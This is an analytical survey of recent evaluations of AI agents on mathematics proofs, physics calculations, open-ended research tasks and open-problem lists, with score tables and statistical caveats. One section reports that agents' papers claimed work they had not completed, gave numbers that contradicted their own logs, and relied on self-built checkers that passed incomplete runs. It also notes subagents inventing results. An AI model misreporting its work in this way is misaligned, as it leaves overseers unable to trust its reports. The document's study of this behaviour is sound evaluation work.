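The third round used proofs of up to 12 pages, up from 8 in June. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists five systems. They include Siege, which Anthropic built on Claude Opus 5.5, and Humanize, which runs on Kimi K3, a model anyone can download. As before, each system had 24 hours and no human input. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives all five results.

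| System | Main model | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Every problem was solved by at least one system. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil cost $1,888 and Astra alone cost $36, so the two more correct answers that ProofCouncil produced cost over $1,800 extra. First Proof also states that ProofCouncil solved two more problems than in June, but this is true only if its missing June answer to problem 6 counts as a success. By June's official grades, it solved three more.

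Referees now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, on a scale from −1 to 1. An incorrect proof could lose points, while a blank answer scored zero for correctness. Suppose a correct proof earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1. If a system has a probability p of being right, the expected score from submitting is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

so it should submit only if p is above one half. Siege withheld answers to five problems and got three of the other five right. Its caution saved the referees some reading, but it didn't make Siege more reliable than Astra alone, which got 7 out of 10 right.

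Citations improved but were still a weak point. Reviewers judged them adequate in four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's.

The scores suggest rapid progress but are a poor measure of it. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against combining the June and October results, because both the problems and the scoring changed. A better comparison would be to run the June systems on the October problems, with access only to material from before the answers were released.

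### TheoPhysEval: unpublished calculations in physics

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) appeared the same month and is a larger test, with 50 unpublished problems from experts in theoretical physics. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less. Each problem has a numerical answer that is hard to guess, so a program can grade the responses.

These problems require known techniques rather than a new idea. Most contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed its parameters. One of the problems is based on a paper about how information escapes from a kind of black hole in five dimensions, and the solver must calculate a related quantity in four. An author of that paper needed about a day to adapt the equations and write the program to solve them. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used the published five-dimensional formulas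 unchanged and got the wrong answer.

Chandra and colleagues ran each agent once with web access and once without it. The agents could write and run programs in both cases.

| Agent's model | Correct out of 50 with web | Correct out of 50 without web |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

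Astra's run with web access cost about $2.33 per problem. It missed only one problem, which no other agent solved either. That problem asked for an equation that would produce a given curve, and its wording was slightly misleading.

Web access made little difference overall and sometimes hurt. On one problem, Opus 5.5 copied the starting values from a related paper instead of using the ones in the question, a mistake it did not make offline. Some problems depend on formulas or notation that a person would have to look up, so Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorized large parts of the physics literature.

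A test built from altered versions of published calculations is exposed to soft contamination by design. That is reasonable if the aim is to test whether agents can adapt known methods, but it makes the scores poor evidence of original thinking. Some contributors also used AI tools to solve their own problems, and Chandra and colleagues say they can't rule out that this leaked the answers. First Proof's zero-retention rule guarded against such leaks in June.

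GPT-6 Astra solved 98% of TheoPhysEval's problems and 70% of First Proof's October set. If it were equally likely to solve every problem in both sets, chance would produce a gap this large only about 1% of the time. TheoPhysEval kept problems that agents could solve, whereas trial models had failed on all of First Proof's June problems. TheoPhysEval also checks only the final number, so an agent could skip the hardest step and still get full marks if its number was right. First Proof's referees often rejected solutions that skipped the hardest step.

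### When the answer key is wrong

At first, Astra seemed to have got several more of the physics problems wrong. When Chandra and colleagues went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the human solutions. In each of these cases, Astra's answer matched the corrected solution.

Faulty keys limit how well a strong system can score. If a share e of the answers in the key is wrong and the system never makes the same mistakes, then

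measured score = (1 − e) × true accuracy.

With four wrong answers among 50, a perfect agent would score 92%, and readers might conclude that it still had something to learn.

Some physics tests have far more errors than that. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an expert review that found faults in 30 of the 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, a test on the physics of materials. After the reviewers repaired 29 of them and dropped one, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 61% to 87%. The 20 sound questions could have contributed at most 40 percentage points to the original score, so the model must also have received credit on some of the faulty ones.

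The same review looked at 230 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. It examined 98 that had been marked wrong and found the test at fault in 86 of them. Removing those 86 questions raised Sol's average from 47% to 79%. This correction is less reliable than the one for CMT-Benchmark because it removes only questions on which the model lost marks. The model might have failed some of these even with a correct key, and any faulty questions on which it happened to match the key stay in.

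TheoPhysEval may have a milder form of this bias. The experts rechecked their work when Astra disagreed with the answer key, but they would have missed any error that Astra also made. Evaluators could avoid this by having a second expert solve a random sample of the problems without seeing any answers. First Proof depends less on a key because its referees read the whole argument, so a system can pass with a proof that differs from the human one.

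## Unpublished research questions graded by the scientists who posed them

Empirical research is harder to grade than a proof, which a referee can reject because one step is wrong. An experiment can run without a fault and still be too small or too badly chosen to answer the question. To address this, in July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two papers that were not yet public and had the papers' own authors grade the results. They call this a shadow evaluation, because the agent works on the same question as the human researchers without seeing what they found.

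Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents could search the web freely because the findings weren't online. The authors had spent months on their questions, so they could judge an answer in more detail than an ordinary reviewer with only a few hours.

### The questions and the budget

The first question was about chatbot personality. Training a language model on cheerful text shifts its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, in a particular direction. The agent had to find out whether such shifts work like coordinates in a space of personality traits, so that researchers could measure and combine them. It also had to test whether a shift affects a behavior the training didn't target.

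The second question was about models such as TabPFN, which read a table of labeled examples and predict the labels of new rows without further training. Their accuracy can drop unnoticed when the new rows differ from the examples. The agent had to design an alarm that works without the correct labels and goes off when accuracy falls, but not when the data change harmlessly.

Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a harness that works with models from different companies. It had $3,000 for model use, separate credit for renting chips, and five days, which Kirgis and colleagues later extended to six. It could check its remaining time and money at any point and delegate work to subagents. One subagent acted as a referee and saw only the finished paper and the conference's review form. Because agents in trial runs had settled on an approach too early, the team barred the agents from writing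 for the first 48 hours unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough.

### How one agent lost its main claim

The agent working on the personality question planned to explore for 42 hours and compare three methods. The first method gave some basic positive results, so the agent dropped the other two and stopped exploring after five hours.

The agent aimed to report that a trait instilled by training carries over to behavior the training didn't cover. An early test found no effect, so the agent dropped that claim. It then used its computing budget to confirm the negative result on several models of different sizes.

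The referee subagent gave the first draft 3 out of 10 and asked for stronger experiments, which the agent ran. One compared changing the model's weights with activation steering, which alters a model's internal signals while it runs. With equal training budgets, changing the weights was no better, which overturned the paper's new main claim. The agent reported that it had finished, although its own review scored the paper below the acceptance threshold. When the team gave it another 24 hours, it spent nine of them testing a new method, which failed. It recorded the failure and stopped, having used just over a third of its $3,000 budget.

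The agent on the other question took a similar path. It tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, then committed to a paper arguing that the model's internal signals can't provide such an alarm. The paper went through ten rounds of review and revision and received a "Weak Reject" in each. The agent finished with 59% of its money unspent.

Both agents treated small early tests as final. Suppose an idea has an even chance of being right, and an experiment would detect the effect only 30% of the time if it existed and would raise a false alarm 5% of the time if it didn't. After a negative result, the chance that the idea is right is

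0.5 × 0.70 / (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.42,

so the researcher has learned very little and should run a larger test. The agents had the money for one. Instead they moved on to a less ambitious idea, and when reviews were bad they added caveats. David Africa, who graded the personality paper, saw the agent's ideas become "narrower and less interesting" with each one it gave up.

### The authors' grades

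| | Personality paper | Alarm paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

Africa objected that the agent had apparently picked its five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) by hand. He also distrusted its main measurement, because the agent trained a model on text typical of a trait and then counted words typical of that trait. This could make the agent's control over the model look stronger than it was.

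Viet Nguyen, who graded the alarm paper, agreed, based on his own research, that the internal signals the agent had tried don't work. But he called the conclusion that no such signal can work "a huge leap". The agent had also proposed an alarm that doesn't use the model's internals, which Nguyen found very close to two published methods. This alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data and 0.60 on real changes, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

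Both authors were impressed by the agents' literature reviews and thought that the agents' early hypotheses resembled their own first ideas. The personality agent found that a model can pick up the style of a misbehaving model without the misbehavior, a result that Africa had not seen in any public paper. But both agents' papers ran over the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

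### Which interventions count as assistance

Kirgis and colleagues record three human interventions during the runs. The first was a software fix for session crashes, which occurred when OpenClaw mishandled a signature that Anthropic attaches to its models' reasoning. The team added a reset that pointed the agent back to its project files with a short note about the error. The reset fired 14 times in the alarm run and 5 times in the personality run, and each time the agent lost some of its accumulated context. The fix contributed nothing to the research and the resets probably did the agents some harm, so it does not count as assistance.

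The 24-hour extension is harder to classify. The agents had already listed what they would do with more time, so nobody had to suggest a remedy. But they had declared themselves finished with hours remaining, and people overruled that decision. Because deciding whether to stop is part of research, the extension was a mild form of assistance.

The third intervention was a request to rewrite the papers because the text was inscrutable. Since people identified this problem, the request counts as help with the write-up, though not with the findings. Even after the rewrite, the papers scored only 1 and 2 out of 4 for clarity.

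The papers failed even with this help, so the help doesn't weaken the negative result. If the authors had accepted the papers, the extension and the rewrite would have counted against any claim that the agents worked alone. Kapoor and colleagues recommend letting people clear obstacles unrelated to the skill under test, but they warn that headline results can overstate an agent's autonomy unless evaluators document every intervention.

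Counts of interventions can also measure different things. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software for reading long agent logs, examines a run on the alarm question with an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. An operator was on call for technical problems but did not direct the research. The log contains 57 operator messages. The agent delegated work to subagents 79 times, and they produced 89% of the run's 13 million tokens. The 57 messages can't be compared directly with the three interventions, because the counts measure different things and come from different runs. Judging how much people helped requires reading the messages themselves, but Kirgis and colleagues withheld the detailed logs of the alarm run that Nguyen graded because the human paper was still unpublished.

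### A different model and harness

The failures might have come from OpenClaw rather than the model, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's harness for its own models. If the agent stopped early, a loop restarted it and gave it feedback from another copy of Sol, which had reviewed its draft.

Sol made the opposite budgeting mistake. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left when it began writing the paper. Nearly 100 hours remained. It found a dataset with real changes, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial ones. But its experiments were again too small, and Kirgis and colleagues judged that it had contributed nothing new. This is the team's own judgment, as the published author reviews cover only the two Opus papers.

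This makes it less likely that a fault in OpenClaw explains the result, but a better harness might still help. Cong Lu, who helped create the automated research system AI Scientist, said that the tested system had too few guardrails and that a more restrictive harness would easily fix some of its problems, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese translation of a Nature news story. Kapoor replied that the team had tried to give the AI a fair chance, even extending its deadline, and was still improving the harness and testing better models.

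The team had also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the harness after the trial runs. The model made sweeping changes based on a single run, and none seemed to address the main problems.

### What the forecasters expected

Before sharing any results, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve of their co-authors how likely an agent's paper was to earn at least a weak accept. These co-authors knew the harness but not the research questions. Their median answer was 30%, and individual answers ranged from 10% or less to 95%.

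Rejection was therefore the expected outcome. A forecaster who gave each paper a 30% chance of acceptance, and treated the two as independent, would have expected both to be rejected about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Two rejections should not have changed that forecast much.

The engineering results were more surprising. Nine of the eleven forecasters who answered the question expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve. The agents debugged crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and the only obstacle they couldn't overcome was the OpenClaw bug. Whether the forecasters were wrong depends partly on whether that bug counts as such a loop, since it would have kept crashing the sessions if nobody had fixed it.

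The forecasters also gave a median 60% chance that an agent would meet a more moderate standard, such as impressing the reviewer with its answer without producing an acceptable paper. The agents' minor findings interested the authors, but neither agent really answered its question, and the standard was too loosely defined to determine whether they met it.

### How to grade research that nobody has done

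A shadow evaluation takes days of an expert's time for each paper. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reduces that time by having scientists write down in advance what a good paper would have to contain. Ten scientists, nearly all of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers, in fields from plasma physics to materials science. As far as the scientists knew, nobody had published these follow-ups.

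In about half the follow-ups, the agent has to improve a method. In the rest, it has to explore a question, such as how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its answer becomes wrong. The agent gets the original paper, its code and data, and a detailed task description. It has to submit a new paper with its own code and logs.

With no correct answer to compare against, Lee and colleagues grade by necessary conditions, which any good follow-up has to meet:

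good follow-up ⇒ condition 1 and condition 2 and … and condition n.

A paper that fails any one condition is not a good follow-up, and the grader can say so without knowing what the ideal paper would look like. But a paper can meet every condition and still be dull or unimportant, so this kind of grading establishes failure more reliably than success.

One of the 15 original papers is about choosing which measurements to take in an X-ray experiment. The follow-up has to reconstruct test functions from fewer measurements. An early draft of the conditions required improvement on a "vast majority" of five functions, a phrase two graders could read differently. After an edit, the condition for the strongest result required the new method to match the older methods' final error with at most half the measurements on at least four of the five functions, which a grader can check from the results.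 Claude Opus 5 drafted the task descriptions and conditions, and the scientists made 112 edits.

The conditions fall into three groups. Integrity means the paper reports honestly what the agent did, completeness means all the required files are there, and sufficiency means the work reaches the standard the scientist set. The agent sees all the conditions before it starts. GPT-6 Astra, acting as judge, checks each condition four times, and the paper has to pass at least three of those checks.

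### Why all 135 papers failed

Nine agents each wrote 15 papers, with web access and no time limit. If an agent judged its work incomplete, the harness restarted it automatically, up to five times, whereas in the shadow evaluations people granted the extension. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed on integrity.

| Agent's model | Passed integrity | Complete | Met the scientist's standard | Met at least 90% of that standard |
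|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The all-or-nothing rule partly explains the zeros in the fourth column. Astra met 84% of the conditions specific to each follow-up. If a paper had 20 such conditions and Astra met each one independently with that probability, it would meet all 20 only about 3% of the time. The last column uses a less strict threshold, which Astra still reached on only 4 of its 15 papers.

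Some of the conditions are also not strictly necessary for good science. In all, 128 papers lacked required files or records, such as a timestamped plan or the logs of individual training runs. Agents that left out the plan failed to follow an instruction they knew about, but this is little evidence of poor research, since a scientist could do excellent work without one. The judge faulted fewer papers, 83, for missing the scientific targets.

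Nobody knows whether those targets can be met, because no human has attempted the follow-ups. If the best possible method needs 60% of the measurements, no researcher could meet a target of 50%. The shadow evaluations have less of this problem, since human researchers had already written a paper on each question.

The integrity failures are more worrying because an agent can always write an honest paper. In 90 papers the text didn't match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work the agent hadn't completed. Some of these faults look like carelessness. Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the program that launched the runs. It then built its checker from that program's list instead of the plan, so the checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete. The agent trusted the checker in every later review.

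Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 submissions and found that agents had checked their own work too leniently in 58. In 34, an agent recognized a shortfall and wrote it up as a limitation instead of fixing it, much as the agents in the shadow evaluations had done.

The two studies seem to disagree on honesty. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that Opus 4.8 had hidden or misrepresented experiments in its final papers. In *Into the Unknown*, all 15 papers by the same model failed on integrity, and in 9 of them it claimed work it hadn't completed. Different definitions explain some of this, because Kirgis and colleagues looked for deception that would make a paper more attractive, whereas Lee and colleagues also count honest mistakes. Supervision may explain some of it too. In the shadow evaluations, subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent had been told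 to check their work and caught every case. Those evaluations also produced only two papers, which is too few to rule out a common problem. False reporting has turned up elsewhere, for instance in InnovationEval, where agents played down the lucky reruns behind their training gains.

### How far to trust the automated judge

Lee and colleagues checked their grading by asking the original authors to read three AI-written papers each, without telling them which agent wrote each one. They then compared the authors' criticisms with the judge's verdicts.

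| What the authors commented on | Criticisms | Covered by the conditions | Judge agreed, where covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper met its goal | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| Major weaknesses | 133 | 94% | 83% |
| Scientific quality and impact | 73 | 75% | 64% |

Every paper in the study fell short, so a judge that rejected everything would have done well on this test. The perfect agreement in the first row therefore doesn't show whether the judge would recognize a successful paper.

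Astra, the top-scoring model, was also the judge. It graded its own papers as well as the other models' and may have favored its own. The three papers that each author read came from Opus 5, Fable 5 and Sol, so the check didn't cover Astra's work. Lee and colleagues chose Astra over Opus 5.5 because its grades were more consistent, though consistent grades can still be biased. Astra gave the same overall grade all four times to 87% of a sample of papers, against 58% for Opus 5.5.

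The last row of the table shows the limit of the method. One scientist complained that the papers "do not tell a story". Another objected that a paper summarized earlier work without explaining how it had motivated the new method. The judge had passed that paper on both relevant conditions because it included the comparisons with earlier work. Lee and colleagues leave criticisms of this kind to human experts.

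### Whether the authors are fair judges

Graders in a shadow evaluation might give a paper a lower grade because they know an AI wrote it, or because they have already answered the same question in their own way. The referees in First Proof, by contrast, did not know which system had written a proof.

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) provides some evidence for the second bias. In its survey, 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas derived from their own papers and gave better ratings to those that resembled their own ideas. The agents in the shadow evaluations started from hypotheses much like the authors' and then moved away from them, so this bias could have counted against the final papers.

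It would have had to be very large to change the outcome, since a borderline accept is 4 out of 6 and the two papers got 2 and 1. Kirgis and colleagues also point out that the agents' own referee, which saw only the finished papers, raised many of the same objections, including that the personality traits were "hand-picked". This supports the criticisms more than the grades, since the referee never accepted any paper and might have rejected good ones too.

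The graders are not independent of the study either. Africa and Nguyen are among its authors, and Africa also took part in the forecasting survey. Stephan Rabanser, a member of the core team, co-wrote the human paper on the alarm question. Some of the core team are publicly skeptical that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway process. They disclose this, and they recruited collaborators with other views. In their essay on the study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan add that they would like future core teams to include people who disagree with them.

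A stronger design would give outside experts the human paper and the agent's paper without saying which is which, though the experts might still guess from the writing. The scientists in *Into the Unknown* are also among its authors, but they fixed their conditions before seeing any AI-written paper, which reduces the problem because they couldn't make the conditions stricter afterwards.

Both studies are small. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the same failures appeared in all five of their runs, counting the two trial runs and the repeat with Sol. That is good evidence that the failures weren't specific to one run, but all five runs used the same two questions, and agents might do better on others. Even an agent that fails all 15 follow-ups could have a true success rate as high as 22% on similar tasks.

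### What a stated question gives away

In both studies, people did some of the research themselves by choosing the question before the agent began. Kirgis and colleagues write that the authors formulated the questions without hinting at promising paths. The brief on the alarm question fits that description poorly, because it lists four features of TabPFN-like models that a detector could exploit and describes a detector that ignores them as "leaving signal on the table". It also requires the solution to depend on what makes these models special.

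Such a brief saves an agent some thinking, but it can also mislead. The agent tested internal signals such as attention and gradients, which Nguyen already knew to be useless. When they failed, it fell back on an alarm that would work with any model, which the brief had discouraged. Each question had only one brief, so there is no way to tell whether the agent would have done better or worse with a plainer one.

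*Into the Unknown* gives agents more guidance. Its task descriptions specify the research direction, the parts of the experiment that must stay fixed and the standard for success. The agents had less to work out for themselves, so their failures are more informative. A success would have shown only that an agent can carry out a scientist's plan.

Other evaluators let the agent choose the question. *rTaste* (2026) provides a recent paper and its code but suggests no gap, direction or hypothesis. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents wrote five papers on questions they chose, and two AI reviewers rated most of them at about workshop level, which is below the standard of a main conference. In 19 of 20 reviews, the reviewer thought the main answer was partly predictable from the study's design. An agent free to choose may pick a question whose answer it can already guess.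 However, these reviews all came from AIs, and Evans found that automated evaluators agree only weakly with experts.

### Blind peer review as a test

Submitting AI-written papers to a conference avoids some of these problems, because the reviewers don't know who wrote them and have no rival answer to defend. Sakana AI sent a workshop at the 2025 ICLR conference three papers by AI Scientist-v2, a system that forms hypotheses, runs experiments and writes papers. One scored above the threshold for acceptance, and the company withdrew it, as it had agreed beforehand.

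Sakana AI reported all three submissions, so readers know that one of three was accepted. A sample this small is compatible with a true acceptance rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

Other developers could keep their failures quiet. Kirgis and colleagues point out that generating a paper costs little, so a developer can submit many and announce only the acceptances. If each paper has a 10% chance and the developer submits 20, the chance of at least one acceptance is

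1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88, or 88%.

The announcement would look the same as one from a developer whose only paper got in.

Chance plays a large part in which papers are accepted, even when the reporting is honest. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers independently. The committees disagreed on roughly one paper in four, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. NeurIPS doesn't expect its reviewers to verify every line, so a paper with false claims about its experiments, like many in *Into the Unknown*, could be accepted.

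Blind review also doesn't show how much people helped. The company Intology reported that its system Zochi had a paper accepted in 2025 at the main ACL conference, which is more selective than a workshop. But people helped prepare the manuscript, review it internally and answer the referees.

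## Lists of open mathematics problems: the Erdős collection and OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Open problems, which mathematicians have posed but not solved, are attractive as tests of AI because a model can't have memorized an answer that doesn't exist. Experts can check a proof without an answer key, and so can a computer if someone writes the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Existing lists also hold hundreds of open problems, many of them decades old, whereas First Proof has to collect new problems for every round.

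A problem on a list of open problems may already have a solution in a paper that hardly anyone has read. Developers also often announce their successes without saying how many problems the system tried or how many attempts it made. Solving ten problems is stronger evidence of ability if the system tried twenty than if it tried a thousand.

### Problems that someone had already solved

The list that AI developers have used most publicly is a website of Paul Erdős's problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom started in 2023. Erdős wrote more than 1,500 papers and scattered his questions across many of them. At the end of October 2025 the site listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them as open.

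That month Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten of the open problems and made progress on eleven more. Bloom objected that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers, and Weil deleted the post, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*. In a more careful account published soon after, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke list ten problems for which the model found published solutions. Finding them was useful because people had been wasting effort on problems that others had already solved, but it is evidence only that GPT-5 can search the literature, not that it can prove new theorems.

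Some of the old solutions are very hard to find. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answered Problem 1089, but the paper's authors seem not to have noticed that they had settled a question of Erdős. Problem 397, which Erdős posed in 1980, is nearly identical to a question on the 2012 exam that selected China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students.

### Aletheia's answers to 700 problems

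From December 2 to 9, 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, the agent it later entered in First Proof, on the 700 Erdős problems then marked as open. It wanted a fuller picture than public announcements give. One part of Aletheia writes a solution, a second part, the verifier, looks for errors in it, and a third revises it. The cycle repeats until the verifier approves the solution or the agent reaches a preset limit.

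The verifier approved answers to 212 problems. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant topics, then quickly narrowed these down, at the risk of some wrong judgments. Specialists examined the remaining answers and consulted outside experts when a proof was correct but might not be new. The counts below come from *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, and the shares are calculated from them.

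| Stage | Problems | Share of all 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Aletheia attempted the problem | 700 | 100% |
| Its verifier approved an answer | 212 | 30.3% |
| Experts could mark the answer right or wrong | 200 | 28.6% |
| The answer was technically correct | 63 | 9.0% |
| It answered the question that Erdős meant | 13 | 1.9% |
| It was new, at least for part of the problem | 4 | 0.6% |
| It was new and settled the whole problem | 2 | 0.3% |

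Experts found fundamental errors in 137 of the 200 answers they could judge, all of which Aletheia's verifier had approved. The verifier may also have rejected correct solutions, which would be missing from the table.

Another 50 answers were correct but worthless because Aletheia had interpreted the problem in a way Erdős clearly didn't intend, often one that made it trivial. For example, if a problem asks whether an equation has a solution, a mathematician would assume that setting every variable to zero doesn't count, but a system that only has to be technically correct could give that as its answer.

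That left 13 good answers. In five cases, Aletheia had found a published solution. In four more, it produced its own argument, but people later discovered an earlier solution. The remaining four answers seemed to be new. They completely solved problems 652 and 1051 and answered one part each of problems 654 and 1040.

Google's team searched Aletheia's logs from the four rediscoveries and found no sign that it had copied the published proofs. Aletheia could still have absorbed them in training, directly or through other papers, a risk the team calls "subconscious plagiarism". A problem's open status is also misleading here because evaluators who believe that no answer exists have no reason to check for contamination.

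The count of new results is slightly uncertain. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* credits Aletheia with four but names five, one of which, problem 935, it also lists as a rediscovery. *From Solvers to Research* counts five seemingly new results and eight already in the literature. Someone probably found an earlier solution to problem 935 after the first count. The Aletheia team describes its classification as an upper bound on novelty, since further searching can only reduce the number of results counted as new.

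Nine of the 13 good answers were already known, and a few problems wrongly labeled as open are enough to produce such a high share. Suppose 5% of the 700 problems, or 35, have forgotten solutions, and an agent finds or reproduces a quarter of them. Suppose it also solves 0.5% of the 665 problems that are open. It would then have about nine old results and three new ones. Problems with forgotten solutions would be 5% of the list but about three quarters of the successes, because a problem that someone once solved in passing is usually easier than one nobody has solved.

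Google reports that 13 of the 200 answers experts could judge, or 6.5%, were meaningfully correct. This figure is useful for deciding whether to trust an answer from Aletheia. A better measure of how often Aletheia solves an open problem divides the number of correct answers, excluding known results, by all 700 problems. This gives 0.6%, or 0.3% for complete solutions.

The successes were also modest. Google's experts thought none of the new solutions was enough for a research paper by itself, although mathematicians and AI systems together later extended the solution to problem 1051 into a paper. The team concluded that many of the Erdős problems had stayed open "out of obscurity rather than difficulty", and an agent that solves only a handful of 700 problems will tend to solve those.

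### Grading what people and AI each contributed

A result can be entirely an AI's work and still be trivial, so the same team proposes grading each result on two scales, with a letter for who did the mathematics and a number for the result's significance.

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| H | People produced the core mathematics, with minor help from AI |
| C | People and AI both made essential contributions |
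| A | AI produced the core mathematics without essential human help |
| 0 | Negligible novelty, suitable for an olympiad or a student exercise |
| 1 | New, but not enough for a research paper |
| 2 | Publishable in a reputable research journal |
| 3 | A major advance, fit for one of the five leading general journals |
| 4 | A landmark of importance to a generation |

The team grades its solution to Erdős problem 1051 as A1 and its other new solutions as A0. Two of the research papers that used Aletheia's work got higher grades.

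The paper on eigenweights is rated A2. Eigenweights are constants that fix the exact form of an equation in arithmetic geometry, a field that applies geometry to questions about numbers. The mathematicians Feng, Yun and Zhang had calculated some of them but had no general formula. They put one family, whose answer they knew, into an internal test at Google. Early models failed, but a later one found the answer with a proof that the three mathematicians preferred to their own. The team then gave Aletheia the general problem. It found the formula without human intervention, using methods from algebraic combinatorics that the three didn't know. People wrote the final paper because the team holds that only people can take responsibility for a paper.

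An A fairly describes who did the mathematics. But people chose the question after watching a model solve a special case, so they had good reason to think the general case was within reach, and the grade doesn't reflect this. The scheme also leaves out how many problems the AI tried, so readers can't tell from an "A2" how often to expect such a result. The eigenweights paper grew out of a larger trial on research problems, and the AI made no progress by itself on most of them. An outsider's grade would also carry more weight, because Tony Feng helped pose the question, wrote the paper and co-led the team that graded it.

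The paper on independent sets is rated C2. An independent set is a set of points in a network, no two of which are directly connected. Physicists use such sets to model gas molecules that repel their neighbors, and the paper proves lower bounds on how many there are. Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo first got the key inequality for a simpler case from Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. For a harder case with two kinds of molecules, Aletheia outlined the proof and suggested using certain "dual sets". Lee and Seo filled in the details, and in places they kept only Aletheia's statements and proved them in their own way.

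People usually imagine the opposite division of labor, in which a mathematician has the idea and a machine works out the details. Both arrangements would get a C, even though they are evidence of very different AI abilities. The grade also doesn't record that Lee and Seo had given the same prompt to other models and found only Aletheia's answer useful. Google's team proposes to publish "interaction cards" alongside the grades to document how people and AI worked together, and these could preserve such details.

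A result counts as H rather than C if a conversation with an AI leads a mathematician to the key idea but the AI makes no real mathematical contribution. This holds even if the research would never have happened without the AI.

### OpenAI's 372 results

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which report solutions or progress on 372 open problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The success rate is therefore

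372 / 4,000 = 9.3%.

The number of manuscripts is a poor measure of success because there are almost two for every problem. The number of problems, 372, is a better measure, but it includes problems on which there was only "progress" as well as those that were solved. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI considers 63% of the 372 problems fully solved and has results on special cases of another 27%.

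| What counts as success | Problems | Share of about 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any progress | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution or a special case | about 335 | 8.4% |
| A full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |

Leaving out partial results lowers the success rate by more than a third, but not all partial results are minor. One of the manuscripts is about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros still in question all lie in the strip where the real part is between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that their real part is always exactly 1/2. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8, which by symmetry rules out zeros in an eighth of the strip on each side. Mathematicians had previously excluded only a narrowing sliver at the edge. This result is partial progress if the listed problem is the Riemann hypothesis, but a full solution if the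 problem is the weaker statement that some strip of fixed width at the edge is free of zeros. The number in the last row of the table therefore depends on how the listed problems are worded.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes how the first errors came to light. On October 7, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript. The other two relied on that manuscript's construction. Within days, 14 more manuscripts had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues call normal for mathematics at this level. Even if each manuscript had dealt with a separate problem, the withdrawals would lower the success rate only from 9.3% to 9.2%.

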